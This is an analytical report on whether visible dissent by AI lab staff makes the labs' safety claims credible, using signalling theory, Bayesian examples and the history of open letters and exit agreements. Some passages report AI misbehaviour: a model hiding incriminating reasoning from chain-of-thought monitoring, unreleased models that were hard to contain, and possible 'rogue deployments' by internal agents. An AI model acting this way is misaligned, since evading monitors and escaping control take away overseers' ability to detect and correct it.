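# Can visible internal dissent make an AI lab's safety claims more credible to outsiders?

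## What outsiders cannot check, and what counts as visible dissent

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. These AI labs regularly tell the public that a model is safe enough to train or release. A safety claim is any public statement by a lab about a model's risk, its safeguards or the lab's own conduct. Most of the evidence for such claims stays inside the company. Occasionally, a lab's current or former staff disagree about its safety in a form that outsiders can see, which this report calls visible dissent.

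Visible internal dissent may not make a lab's safety claims more credible. A lab that lets its own people contradict it seems to have little to hide, but a lab that knows outsiders reason this way has a motive to arrange some harmless dissent. Much dissent is also evidence against the claim it disputes.

Outsiders cannot check some of the safety claims that labs publish. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against the intentions of the people in charge of it) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result may well be right, but readers cannot rerun the simulation, because the tasks are internal, and the number of flags depends on how the flagging works. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely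 than Sol to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer. If the flagging relied on that reasoning, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that had become harder to detect. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's staff can read the transcripts to investigate this.

### What a lab knows

Outsiders can check the least about models that a lab has built but not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the sources, these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and staff are debating whether to release future models or even train them. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements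 that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to a recent model whose pre-training (the first stage of training) it had delayed for security reasons. The article does not name its sources or include test results, and readers cannot check either the sources' claims or the companies' replies.

Many people use released models, and some of them look for faults. Companies often make improvements once problems become visible, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), whereas information about models in internal use becomes public only when the company chooses. Drug makers, by contrast, must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

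The rules for AI are looser. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 makes developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and that the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies what a developer must disclose about its internal models or what it must make public. The paper's list of what outsiders would need suggests what is missing, including how long internal models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool its monitors. Labs do publish some information about internal use. Anthropic, for instance, revealed that staff had reported a mean fourfold productivity gain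 from one of its models before its wider release.

Labs publish some unflattering test results, as OpenAI did with Astra's chain of thought, but outsiders don't know how many tests a lab ran or which ones it left out. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Outsiders who have heard of that hack still don't know how many smaller incidents were never disclosed. Charnock and colleagues think that labs could deal with most of the risks of disclosure by publishing redacted summaries and giving the details to trusted third parties. They concede that this may not work for practices that would simply look bad, which are presumably the ones outsiders would most like to hear about.

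Outsiders also cannot check the reasons for a decision to go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff criticise a draft risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated officer read that criticism and make the final decision. They then pass the decision and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The public gets a redacted report with the company's reasoning but has no right to see the criticism.

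Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two plausible reasons for some of this secrecy: certain safety information would help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. But an outsider can't tell whether a company redacted something for those reasons or to spare itself embarrassment.

### Documents, frameworks and evaluators

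Most safety claims reach the public in one of two documents. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is periodic, and in it the lab argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months. It must cover every publicly deployed model, but an unreleased model only if Anthropic itself determines that the model could pose risks significantly beyond those in earlier reports. (Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically.)

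That policy is a voluntary safety framework, a document in which a lab sets out how it intends to assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that had followed by early 2026. Because the frameworks are voluntary, each lab writes its own rules and can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund largely accepted that reasoning and welcomed the new risk reports. But they also observed that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

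Outside evaluators are organisations that test a lab's models or examine its safety arguments without being part of the lab. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR runs on donations and states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, though labs give it access to models and free usage. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Evaluators also reveal information that no lab had put in a system card. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", though not highly robust ones.

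What an evaluator may publish depends on terms that the lab has to agree to, and these have varied a lot within a few months:

- For a check on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.
- For a review in October, Anthropic held a right to veto the whole text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.
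- That same month Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

The first large product of the new access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose the redactions. It had also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly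 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in that version than in the public one that the speed-up fell short of a factor of two. Outsiders still have to rely on trust, but in METR rather than Anthropic. That seems a clear improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

### Staff as witnesses

Employees can see what goes on without a negotiated agreement. Anthropic promises in its policy to give the unredacted risk report to at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. Williams and Freund described the February version of the policy as giving the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff. If that is correct, fewer people can now compare the unredacted report with the redacted one. Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer when a report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and redactions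 have removed what a reasonable outside researcher would need. Company leaders and the trust decide whether redactions go that far, and the policy says that employees with the full text can raise concerns if they believe so.

Staff also have the expertise to interpret what they see, which matters because raw evidence is often inconclusive. METR found several plausible interpretations for much of the evidence Anthropic showed it, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to combine it.

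In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that as long as governments did not oversee the labs effectively, staff were among the few people who could hold them accountable to the public. Laws such as SB 53 have since added some reporting duties, but the argument still applies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the internal use of AI models, proposes whistleblower channels alongside disclosure to selected outsiders, to catch threats that would otherwise go undetected.

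Still, staff are imperfect witnesses, most concretely because they have money at stake. Labs pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over time. Someone who leaves early normally gives up any unvested shares, and someone who stays holds shares that could lose value if the public believes a warning. A lab can also restrict what former employees say through a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise a current or former employer. The 2024 signatories asked labs to renounce such terms for risk-related concerns and to stop using vested shares as a means of punishment. Anthropic now promises in its policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

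Confidentiality duties still apply when employees are allowed to criticize their lab. An employee may be free to say that a model is dangerous but not to show the test that persuaded them. Outsiders then have two safety claims they cannot check, the lab's and the critic's.

Staff can also be wrong about what goes on around them, since each sees mainly the work of one team. Anthropic's February risk report rested partly on a survey of employees about their use of its models. METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. If engineers struggle to judge how much a tool speeds up their own work, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe deserve at least as much caution. Insiders also disagree with each other.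 Some of the people who spoke to Mills think the control problem is fixable, while others want the labs to stop training new models altogether.

Loyalty to colleagues or to the lab's mission will keep some people quiet. Some people also take a safety job because they already think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so if they later warn of catastrophe, the warning may not reflect anything they learned inside the lab. It helps to ask what the person believed on arrival and what has changed since. These two biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

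### Five routes into public view

Disagreement inside a lab becomes visible in roughly five ways, which differ in who speaks and who controls publication:

- In an open letter, a group of current and former staff speaks, some of them perhaps without giving their names, and the signatories decide what to publish and when.
- In a resignation, a departing employee speaks and controls the statement, within the limits of whatever contracts that person has signed.
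- When serving staff criticise their lab in public, they decide what to publish, and the lab decides whether they keep their jobs.
- When a lab prints an internal review in a system card or risk report, staff write the criticism and the lab decides whether anyone outside gets to read it.
- Through a reporting channel, an employee speaks, often anonymously, to a designated executive, a board or a regulator, and the recipient decides whether the public ever hears of it.

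Some cases are hard to classify. Staff who talk to a journalist without giving their names, as Mills's sources did, are most like serving critics, except that the journalist controls publication and the lab may never learn whom to punish. METR's reviews are not staff dissent, even when the reviewers have desks at Anthropic. Outsiders can often see only that a reporting channel exists. Anthropic's policy requires quarterly updates to the board about reports of noncompliance, but the company "may" notify the public of a serious, substantiated report.

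Who controls publication matters because it is easy to confuse two questions: whether the dissenter is right about the risk, and whether the lab's tolerance of dissent is a reason to trust its honesty. An employee can be wrong about a model at a lab that has concealed nothing, and a lab can publish a well-founded objection while hiding something worse. The evidence for the first question is the dissenter's access, competence and reasons. The second depends on whether the lab could have punished or prevented the dissent but chose not to, and whether that choice would have been too damaging for a lab with more to hide (what economists call a costly signal).

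The leaks to Mills, in which more than two dozen sources described the same worry, are some evidence that the worry has a basis, even if outsiders can't see what it is. But they earn OpenAI and Anthropic almost no credit for openness, because neither company chose to let those people speak. A lab does choose to print a critical review in its system card, so the review could count in the lab's favour. However, a less honest lab could use the same control over the text to print only the objections that would do it little harm.

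## When dissent carries information: costly signals and the meaning of silence

How much an outsider can learn from someone who knows more and has a stake in the outcome depends largely on what it would cost that person to mislead. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an act that shows something about the actor because another kind of actor would find it too expensive. Most safety claims are fairly close to cheap talk. Dissent that a lab could have stopped but tolerated can be a costly signal, but only under conditions that a lab can easily undermine.

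### How much cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how risky an AI model is. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the message can convey coarse information even though lying carries no direct penalty. The sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

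Suppose a model has a risk score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and the lab wants outsiders to believe a score 10 points below the true one. Exact reports can't work, because if outsiders believed the lab's number, the lab would subtract 10. Outsiders would learn to add 10 back, and the lab would then subtract more.

Two vague messages can be credible, however. Say the lab calls any score up to 70 "low" and anything above it "high". Outsiders who hear "low" expect 35 on average, and those who hear "high" expect 85. If the true score is exactly 70, the lab wants outsiders to believe 60, which is 25 points from both 35 and 85, so it is indifferent between the two words. Below 70 it prefers "low" and above 70 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. Three honest categories are impossible with a bias this large. If the lab wanted to understate the score by 25 points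 or more, even two would be impossible, and its messages would convey no information about the score.

In general, talk can be more informative when the two parties want more similar things. A lab and the public both lose from a catastrophe, so the lab has some reason to be honest, but it gains more than the public does from a release. We should therefore expect a word like "low" in a risk report to cover a wide range of risk levels.

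Some safety claims are riskier to fake than others. A lab that invents a test result, for example, has to worry about staff, evaluators and courts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a family of models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. In these models, outsiders treat silence as bad news. The lab with the best result publishes it, the lab with the next best result publishes so that it isn't grouped with the rest, and so on, until outsiders assume the worst of any lab that has published nothing. This reasoning fails when outsiders don't know whether a result exists, which is usually the case with AI labs.

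If employees don't speak out against a safety claim, their silence suggests that there is no bad news, provided that they would have spoken if there were, since employees who do speak out mostly bring bad news. The lab's own silence suggests bad news, because a lab has reason to publish good news.

### Why the cost has to differ between senders

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how education could reveal productivity even if it taught nothing useful. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

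A less productive applicant gets 2 − *y\** by studying and 1 by not studying, so studying isn't worthwhile if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − *y\**/2 by studying, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. So if the requirement *y\** is between 1 and 2, all of the more productive applicants study and none of the less productive ones do.

Education sorts applicants only if it costs the two groups different amounts. Otherwise both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. But a difference in cost isn't always enough. Spence pointed out that if education came only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, one unit would cost too little to keep the less productive applicants out, and three would cost too much for anybody.

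He also found cases in which everyone meets the requirement, so meeting it conveys nothing. This situation can last because an applicant who stopped studying would look like one of the less productive ones. Dissent procedures could become similarly uninformative if every lab kept one because its absence would look bad.

Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Labs, by contrast, publish safety claims every few months and will find it harder to persuade people after being caught misleading them, so their word deserves more trust than an applicant's. But Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken beliefs about education. Outsiders seldom learn whether a safety claim was sound, because a safeguard that nobody has seriously attacked looks much like one that works. A mistaken belief about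 what tolerating dissent proves could therefore persist for years.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the quarrel on OpenAI's board

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*. The report sorted costly signals into four types from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), an international relations paper. The last column of this table extends these types to dissent.

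| Type | When the sender pays | Example in AI from CSET | Possible counterpart for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking a public commitment | A public commitment to test models | A public promise not to punish critics |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Investment in testing facilities | Setting up a reporting channel that managers don't control |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | Printing staff criticism in every risk report |
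| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset some of it later | Investment in more interpretable models | Showing unredacted reports to most staff, which hurts less if the lab fixes what they find |

Quek tested all four types of costly signal in experiments and found that each could improve credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when costs were low. This is mildly encouraging for labs, although the experiments concerned signals between states.

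CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down or fails to keep its word. Spence's condition is slightly different, requiring that the signal be harder for a dishonest sender to give than for an honest one. A promise not to punish critics puts little burden on an honest lab, and little on a dishonest one if nobody finds out that it punishes them anyway. Outsiders can learn something from the promise only if they have a decent chance of noticing when a lab breaks it.

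One of the report's case studies praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. It described OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as a less successful signal and suggested that the release of ChatGPT had spurred "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. The praise is reasonable if Anthropic had a product ready to sell. But a lab with an unfinished chatbot could have described its delay in the same way without losing any revenue, and outsiders would have had trouble telling the difference.

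Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confronted her about it and then approached other directors one by one about replacing her. The directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which summarises an account in The New Yorker. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

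Toner was blunter in an interview the following May. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, while the board was already discussing whether to fire him. She described this as one example in a pattern of dishonesty that had gone on for years, and thought the press had made too much of the report. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

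The dispute resurfaced in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of pursuing profit without his knowledge. Toner testified (Fortune, 2026), and Altman denied under cross-examination that he had misled anyone in the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury sided with Altman, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims concerned OpenAI's shift away from its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the boardroom is right.

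Toner was a director rather than an employee, and many chief executives would object if a director publicly praised a competitor. Altman's anger is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything about its models. But if a director risks her seat by comparing the company unfavourably with a rival, outsiders should give less weight to what directors say in its favour, and to their silence.

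### The employee's price and the lab's price

When an employee criticises a lab in public and keeps the job, outsiders receive two signals, one from the employee, who risks pay and career, and one from the lab, which risks exposure.

When employees sacrifice something to speak out, the sacrifice is evidence that they are sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity in OpenAI so that its exit agreement wouldn't bind him, and it is hard to see why someone who doubted his own warning would do that. Sincere people can still be wrong, though, and someone who is already rich or has an offer from a rival lab sacrifices much less by speaking.

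When a lab tolerates its critics, employees risk little by speaking, so outsiders learn less about how strongly they believe their criticism. The few who still speak at a lab that punishes critics are more convincing, but the lab can't claim any credit for them.

The lab's price for tolerating dissent includes embarrassment, managers' time, and material for competitors and lawyers. An honest lab pays all of that. A lab that is concealing something pays it too, and also runs the risk that an employee will reveal the secret. Let *B* be what a lab gains in trust if outsiders read its tolerance as a sign of honesty. Tolerance separates honest labs from concealing ones only if

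cost to the honest lab ≤ *B* < cost to the concealing lab.

Suppose that *B* is 10 and that tolerating dissent costs the honest lab 6 and the concealing lab 15. (These numbers, like all those below, are made up to show the reasoning.) The honest lab gains 4 by tolerating dissent, while the concealing lab would lose 5. Only the honest lab therefore tolerates dissent, so an outsider who sees a lab do so can infer that it is honest.

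If the concealing lab can choose who speaks, it might pick employees who know nothing of the secret, which removes most of the risk of exposure. Its cost of tolerating dissent then falls from 15 to 5, and since *B* is still 10, it has a net gain of 5. Both labs now tolerate dissent, so dissent no longer helps outsiders tell them apart. An outsider who thought beforehand that there was an even chance of the lab being honest should still think so afterwards. The concealing lab's cost is even lower than that of the honest lab, which lets anyone speak.

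Once outsiders realize this, *B* should shrink, because tolerating dissent no longer distinguishes the honest lab. That lab may then stop tolerating it, or both labs may continue because stopping would look suspicious, as in Spence's case of the requirement that everyone meets. To restore the signal, the honest lab has to visibly give up control over who speaks.

The condition can also fail without staged dissent. If *B* were 4, neither lab would tolerate dissent, and honest labs would look just like the others. If *B* were 20, both labs would tolerate it, because a reputation for openness would be worth the risk even to a lab with something to hide. So regulators and customers should not necessarily reward openness as generously as possible.

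*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It raises two related difficulties that also apply fairly well to companies. First, the future gains from misbehaving can be so large that they outweigh anything a sender gives up today. A lab that expects its next model to transform the economy might readily accept a loss of 15 to be left alone until then. Second, senders change. Standard signalling models assume that an honest sender stays honest, but a lab can replace its leaders, or the same leaders can come to want different things as they get closer to great power. A lab that tolerated its critics two years ago may therefore have different motives now.

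### What outsiders can infer from silence

None of this shows whether the disputed safety claim is true. To judge that, an outsider needs Bayes' rule, which determines how much to change a belief by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose that an outsider starts out 70% confident that a safety claim is sound. Let *d* be the chance of visible dissent if the claim is unsound, and *f* the chance of visible dissent if it is sound. Then:

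- after dissent, the chance that the claim is sound is 0.7*f* / (0.7*f* + 0.3*d*);
- after silence, it is 0.7(1 − *f*) / (0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3(1 − *d*)).

In a hypothetical open lab, staff object to 60% of unsound claims and 10% of sound ones. If 70 of the lab's 100 claims are sound, staff object to 7 of those and to 18 of the 30 unsound ones. Only 7 of the 25 disputed claims are then sound (28%), compared with 63 of the 75 undisputed claims (84%).

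In a closed lab, fear or contracts suppress four-fifths of the dissent, whether or not the claim is sound. In another lab, staff complain nearly as often about sound claims as about unsound ones. The same calculation gives these results:

| Lab | *d* | *f* | Chance claim is sound after silence | Chance claim is sound after dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Closed | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
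| Staff always complain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Dissent lowers outsiders' confidence in a claim equally at the open and closed labs, because at both it is six times as likely when the claim is unsound as when it is sound. Silence raises their confidence from 0.70 to 0.84 at the open lab but hardly changes it at the closed lab, where staff would probably have kept quiet anyway. Tolerating dissent therefore mainly makes silence informative. At the lab where staff always complain, outsiders learn little from either silence or dissent.

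A lab can't use openness to make its claims more believable on average. At the open lab, confidence rises to 0.84 in three cases out of four and falls to 0.28 in the fourth, which averages out to the original 0.70. But average confidence in a sound claim is higher at the open lab than at the closed one (about 0.78 versus 0.71), while average confidence in an unsound claim is lower (about 0.50 versus 0.67). A lab with unsound claims therefore loses more from being open than a lab with sound claims gains. Spence's argument needs this difference in signaling costs, which here comes from the employees' knowledge.

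With the same numbers, dissent can count against a claim and in favour of the lab. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be open or closed. Dissent becomes visible over 25% of claims at an open lab and 5% at a closed one. Seeing dissent therefore raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that the lab is open from 50% to 83%, while lowering their confidence in the disputed claim from 70% to 28%. If the lab then makes another claim that also starts at 70%, and nobody objects, the outsider can be about 82% confident in it, compared with 77% without the earlier dissent.

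"Open" here means only that objections tend to reach the public, either because the lab tolerates them or because it fails to stop leaks. In both cases, later silence becomes more informative.

### Where the assumptions fail

The example assumes that staff know when a claim is unsound. If the lab shows the relevant tests to only a few people, *d* falls. Suppose it falls from 0.6 to 0.3 at the open lab while *f* stays at 0.1. Silence then raises confidence to 0.75 instead of 0.84, and dissent lowers it only to 0.44. A lab could truthfully say that it never punishes critics and still make staff silence nearly uninformative by restricting what staff can see. Anthropic's promise to show at least 200 employees the unredacted risk report therefore matters about as much as its promise on non-disparagement terms.

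Silence also means much less a week after a release than a year after, because employees need time to notice a problem, raise it internally and give up on getting an answer.

Counting objections works only if people make up their minds independently. Suppose confidence in a claim starts at 0.70, and each of two employees is six times as likely to object to an unsound claim as to a sound one. One objection lowers confidence to 0.28. A second lowers it to about 0.06 if the two employees reached their views separately, but leaves it at 0.28 if the second is merely repeating the first.

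Silence has the same problem, because employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. They work for the same company, sign similar contracts and watch what happens to the first person who complains. If 20 employees know of a flaw and each has an independent 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If they all take their cue from one respected colleague, the chance may be closer to 10%. The silence of a thousand employees may therefore be little better as evidence of safety than the silence of a few.

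Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that outsiders know *d* and *f*. Nobody has a list of sound and unsound safety claims from which to calculate them, and a lab has a strong incentive to look more open than it is. Both values also vary with the type of complaint. A complaint that names a missing test gives outsiders something to ask the lab about. When the safety claim is sound, employees are presumably less likely to make such a complaint than to voice general unease.

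OpenAI's former staff show how badly outsiders can misjudge these chances. Until May 2024, few people outside the company knew that its exit agreements forbade criticism and put departing employees' vested equity at risk. Jacob Hilton, who signed one, said that it also forbade him to disclose the agreement itself. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the terms, but departing staff couldn't be sure that it never would. Hetzner describes the agreement as a key reason why so few people besides Jan Leike, a departing safety lead, spoke up. Anyone reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former employees had wrongly assumed that they were free to criticize the company.

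## Open letters: the right to warn and the petitions that followed

In mid-May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements included a lifelong ban on criticising the company. People who refused to sign could lose vested shares that might be worth millions of dollars. Even those who kept their shares could have trouble selling them, because OpenAI was a private company and former staff could normally sell only at sales it organised, from which it could exclude them.

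A few days later Piper published internal documents showing that Altman had signed some of the papers that gave the company these powers. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that he hadn't known about them, although chief executives do sign things they haven't read closely.

OpenAI retreated quickly. Altman apologised, and the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released former employees from existing non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. The speed of the retreat suggests that the terms were useful to OpenAI only while they were secret. Once outsiders knew about them, the silence of former employees no longer reassured anyone, and the terms were bringing the company bad publicity. The retreat freed people to speak, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI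 had become more open.

### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argued that labs know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. It also argued that labs have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this. Half a year earlier, OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired Altman but failed to keep him out.

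That left the staff to raise concerns, but confidentiality agreements let them do so only with the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

This is a good argument that staff are well placed to warn the public, but the letter contains no warning about a particular model or decision. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. Confidentiality is a fair excuse, since they were asking for permission to give details. Still, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the letter about how dangerous OpenAI's models were. They could learn more about the company's contracts, because they could check the complaint against the terms Piper had already published.

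The signatories asked labs to commit to four principles:

- **Non-disparagement:** a lab will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares.
- **Anonymous reporting:** a lab will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- **Open criticism:** a lab will let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
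- **Confidential information:** a lab will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these goes much further than the others because it asks a company to tolerate breaches of confidentiality. The signatories softened it by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first.

Most of the signatories had worked at OpenAI:

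| Employer | Serving staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4, all anonymous | 7, of whom 5 gave their names |
| Google DeepMind | 1, named | 1, named |

Anonymity reduces the risk of dissenting. An employee who would lose $1 million if identified, and who puts the chance of that at one in twenty, risks $50,000 on average. That is still a lot of money, but outsiders don't know what odds the employee had in mind, so they can't tell how much the employee risked by signing.

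Anonymity also makes dissent harder to check. Readers of the letter couldn't tell whether the four current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously worked in safety testing or sales, and couldn't ask them what they had seen. Readers had to rely on the named signatories, who presumably knew who their anonymous colleagues were.

OpenAI deserves no credit for tolerating those four people, because it couldn't punish staff it couldn't identify. It may even count against the company that all four still chose to hide their names less than two weeks after it renounced its exit terms. But four people are a small sample, and every company has some cautious employees.

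Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only serving employee who signed the 2024 letter by name, and he still worked there when he signed another letter two years later. This is slight evidence in Google's favour, and would be stronger if the 2024 letter had been mainly about Google.

### What the labs have adopted

According to Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, OpenAI replied that it already had regular question sessions with the board, office hours with its leaders, and an anonymous "integrity hotline". These channels take concerns to the company itself, and the signatories had complained that staff had no others.

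By late 2026 the labs had gone furthest on non-disparagement. OpenAI had released its former staff from non-disparagement obligations, and Anthropic had committed in writing to limit them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, rules out non-disparagement obligations that "could impede or discourage" employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anthropic may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that it exists.

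The right to disclose the clause is probably the most valuable part. OpenAI's terms lasted as long as they did partly because the people who signed them couldn't mention them. If Anthropic broke its promise, the person affected could point to both the promise and the contract.

The commitment doesn't define "safety concern", however, so a former employee who wanted to accuse Anthropic's leaders of misleading the board, or to object to a military contract, might need a lawyer to find out whether it applied. It also doesn't mention vested shares or change confidentiality duties. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

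Progress on anonymous reporting is partial. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, but the process covers breaches of its own policy rather than risks in general, and the reports go to people inside the company.

Open criticism has become fairly common, at least among some researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes "largely freewheeling" company policies that let top researchers argue about AI on social media. She presents this freedom as a perk for people who are so hard to replace that some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that tolerates critics because they are hard to replace may be no more honest than one that fires them, and it may not tolerate criticism from less sought-after staff.

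The labs have conceded least on the disclosure of confidential information. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches of its policy internally, but that promise doesn't cover someone who publishes a confidential test result. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the firings were justified, they must have discouraged others from making confidential information public.

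### Letters about the Pentagon

In 2025, former OpenAI employees and others asked state attorneys general to act against the company's restructuring plans, Goldman reported in Fortune. That December, Paoli (2025) covered a letter from Amazon employees who feared the company's use of AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. Hundreds of current employees at the leading AI labs signed letters in 2026. More than 700 OpenAI employees had signed one in November 2023 to demand Altman's reinstatement.

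A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense prompted several of the 2026 letters. The department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk".

Google and OpenAI employees answered with a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "continue to refuse" the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes them as writing that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". So part of the letter's purpose was to inform other employees rather than the public.

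The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February and nearly 900 by 10 March. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, about half of the early signatories withheld their names, but all were verified current employees, and the organisers belonged to neither company. This fixed one weakness of the 2024 letter, because outsiders could trust that the anonymous signatories existed and worked where they claimed to, though they still couldn't judge what each one knew.

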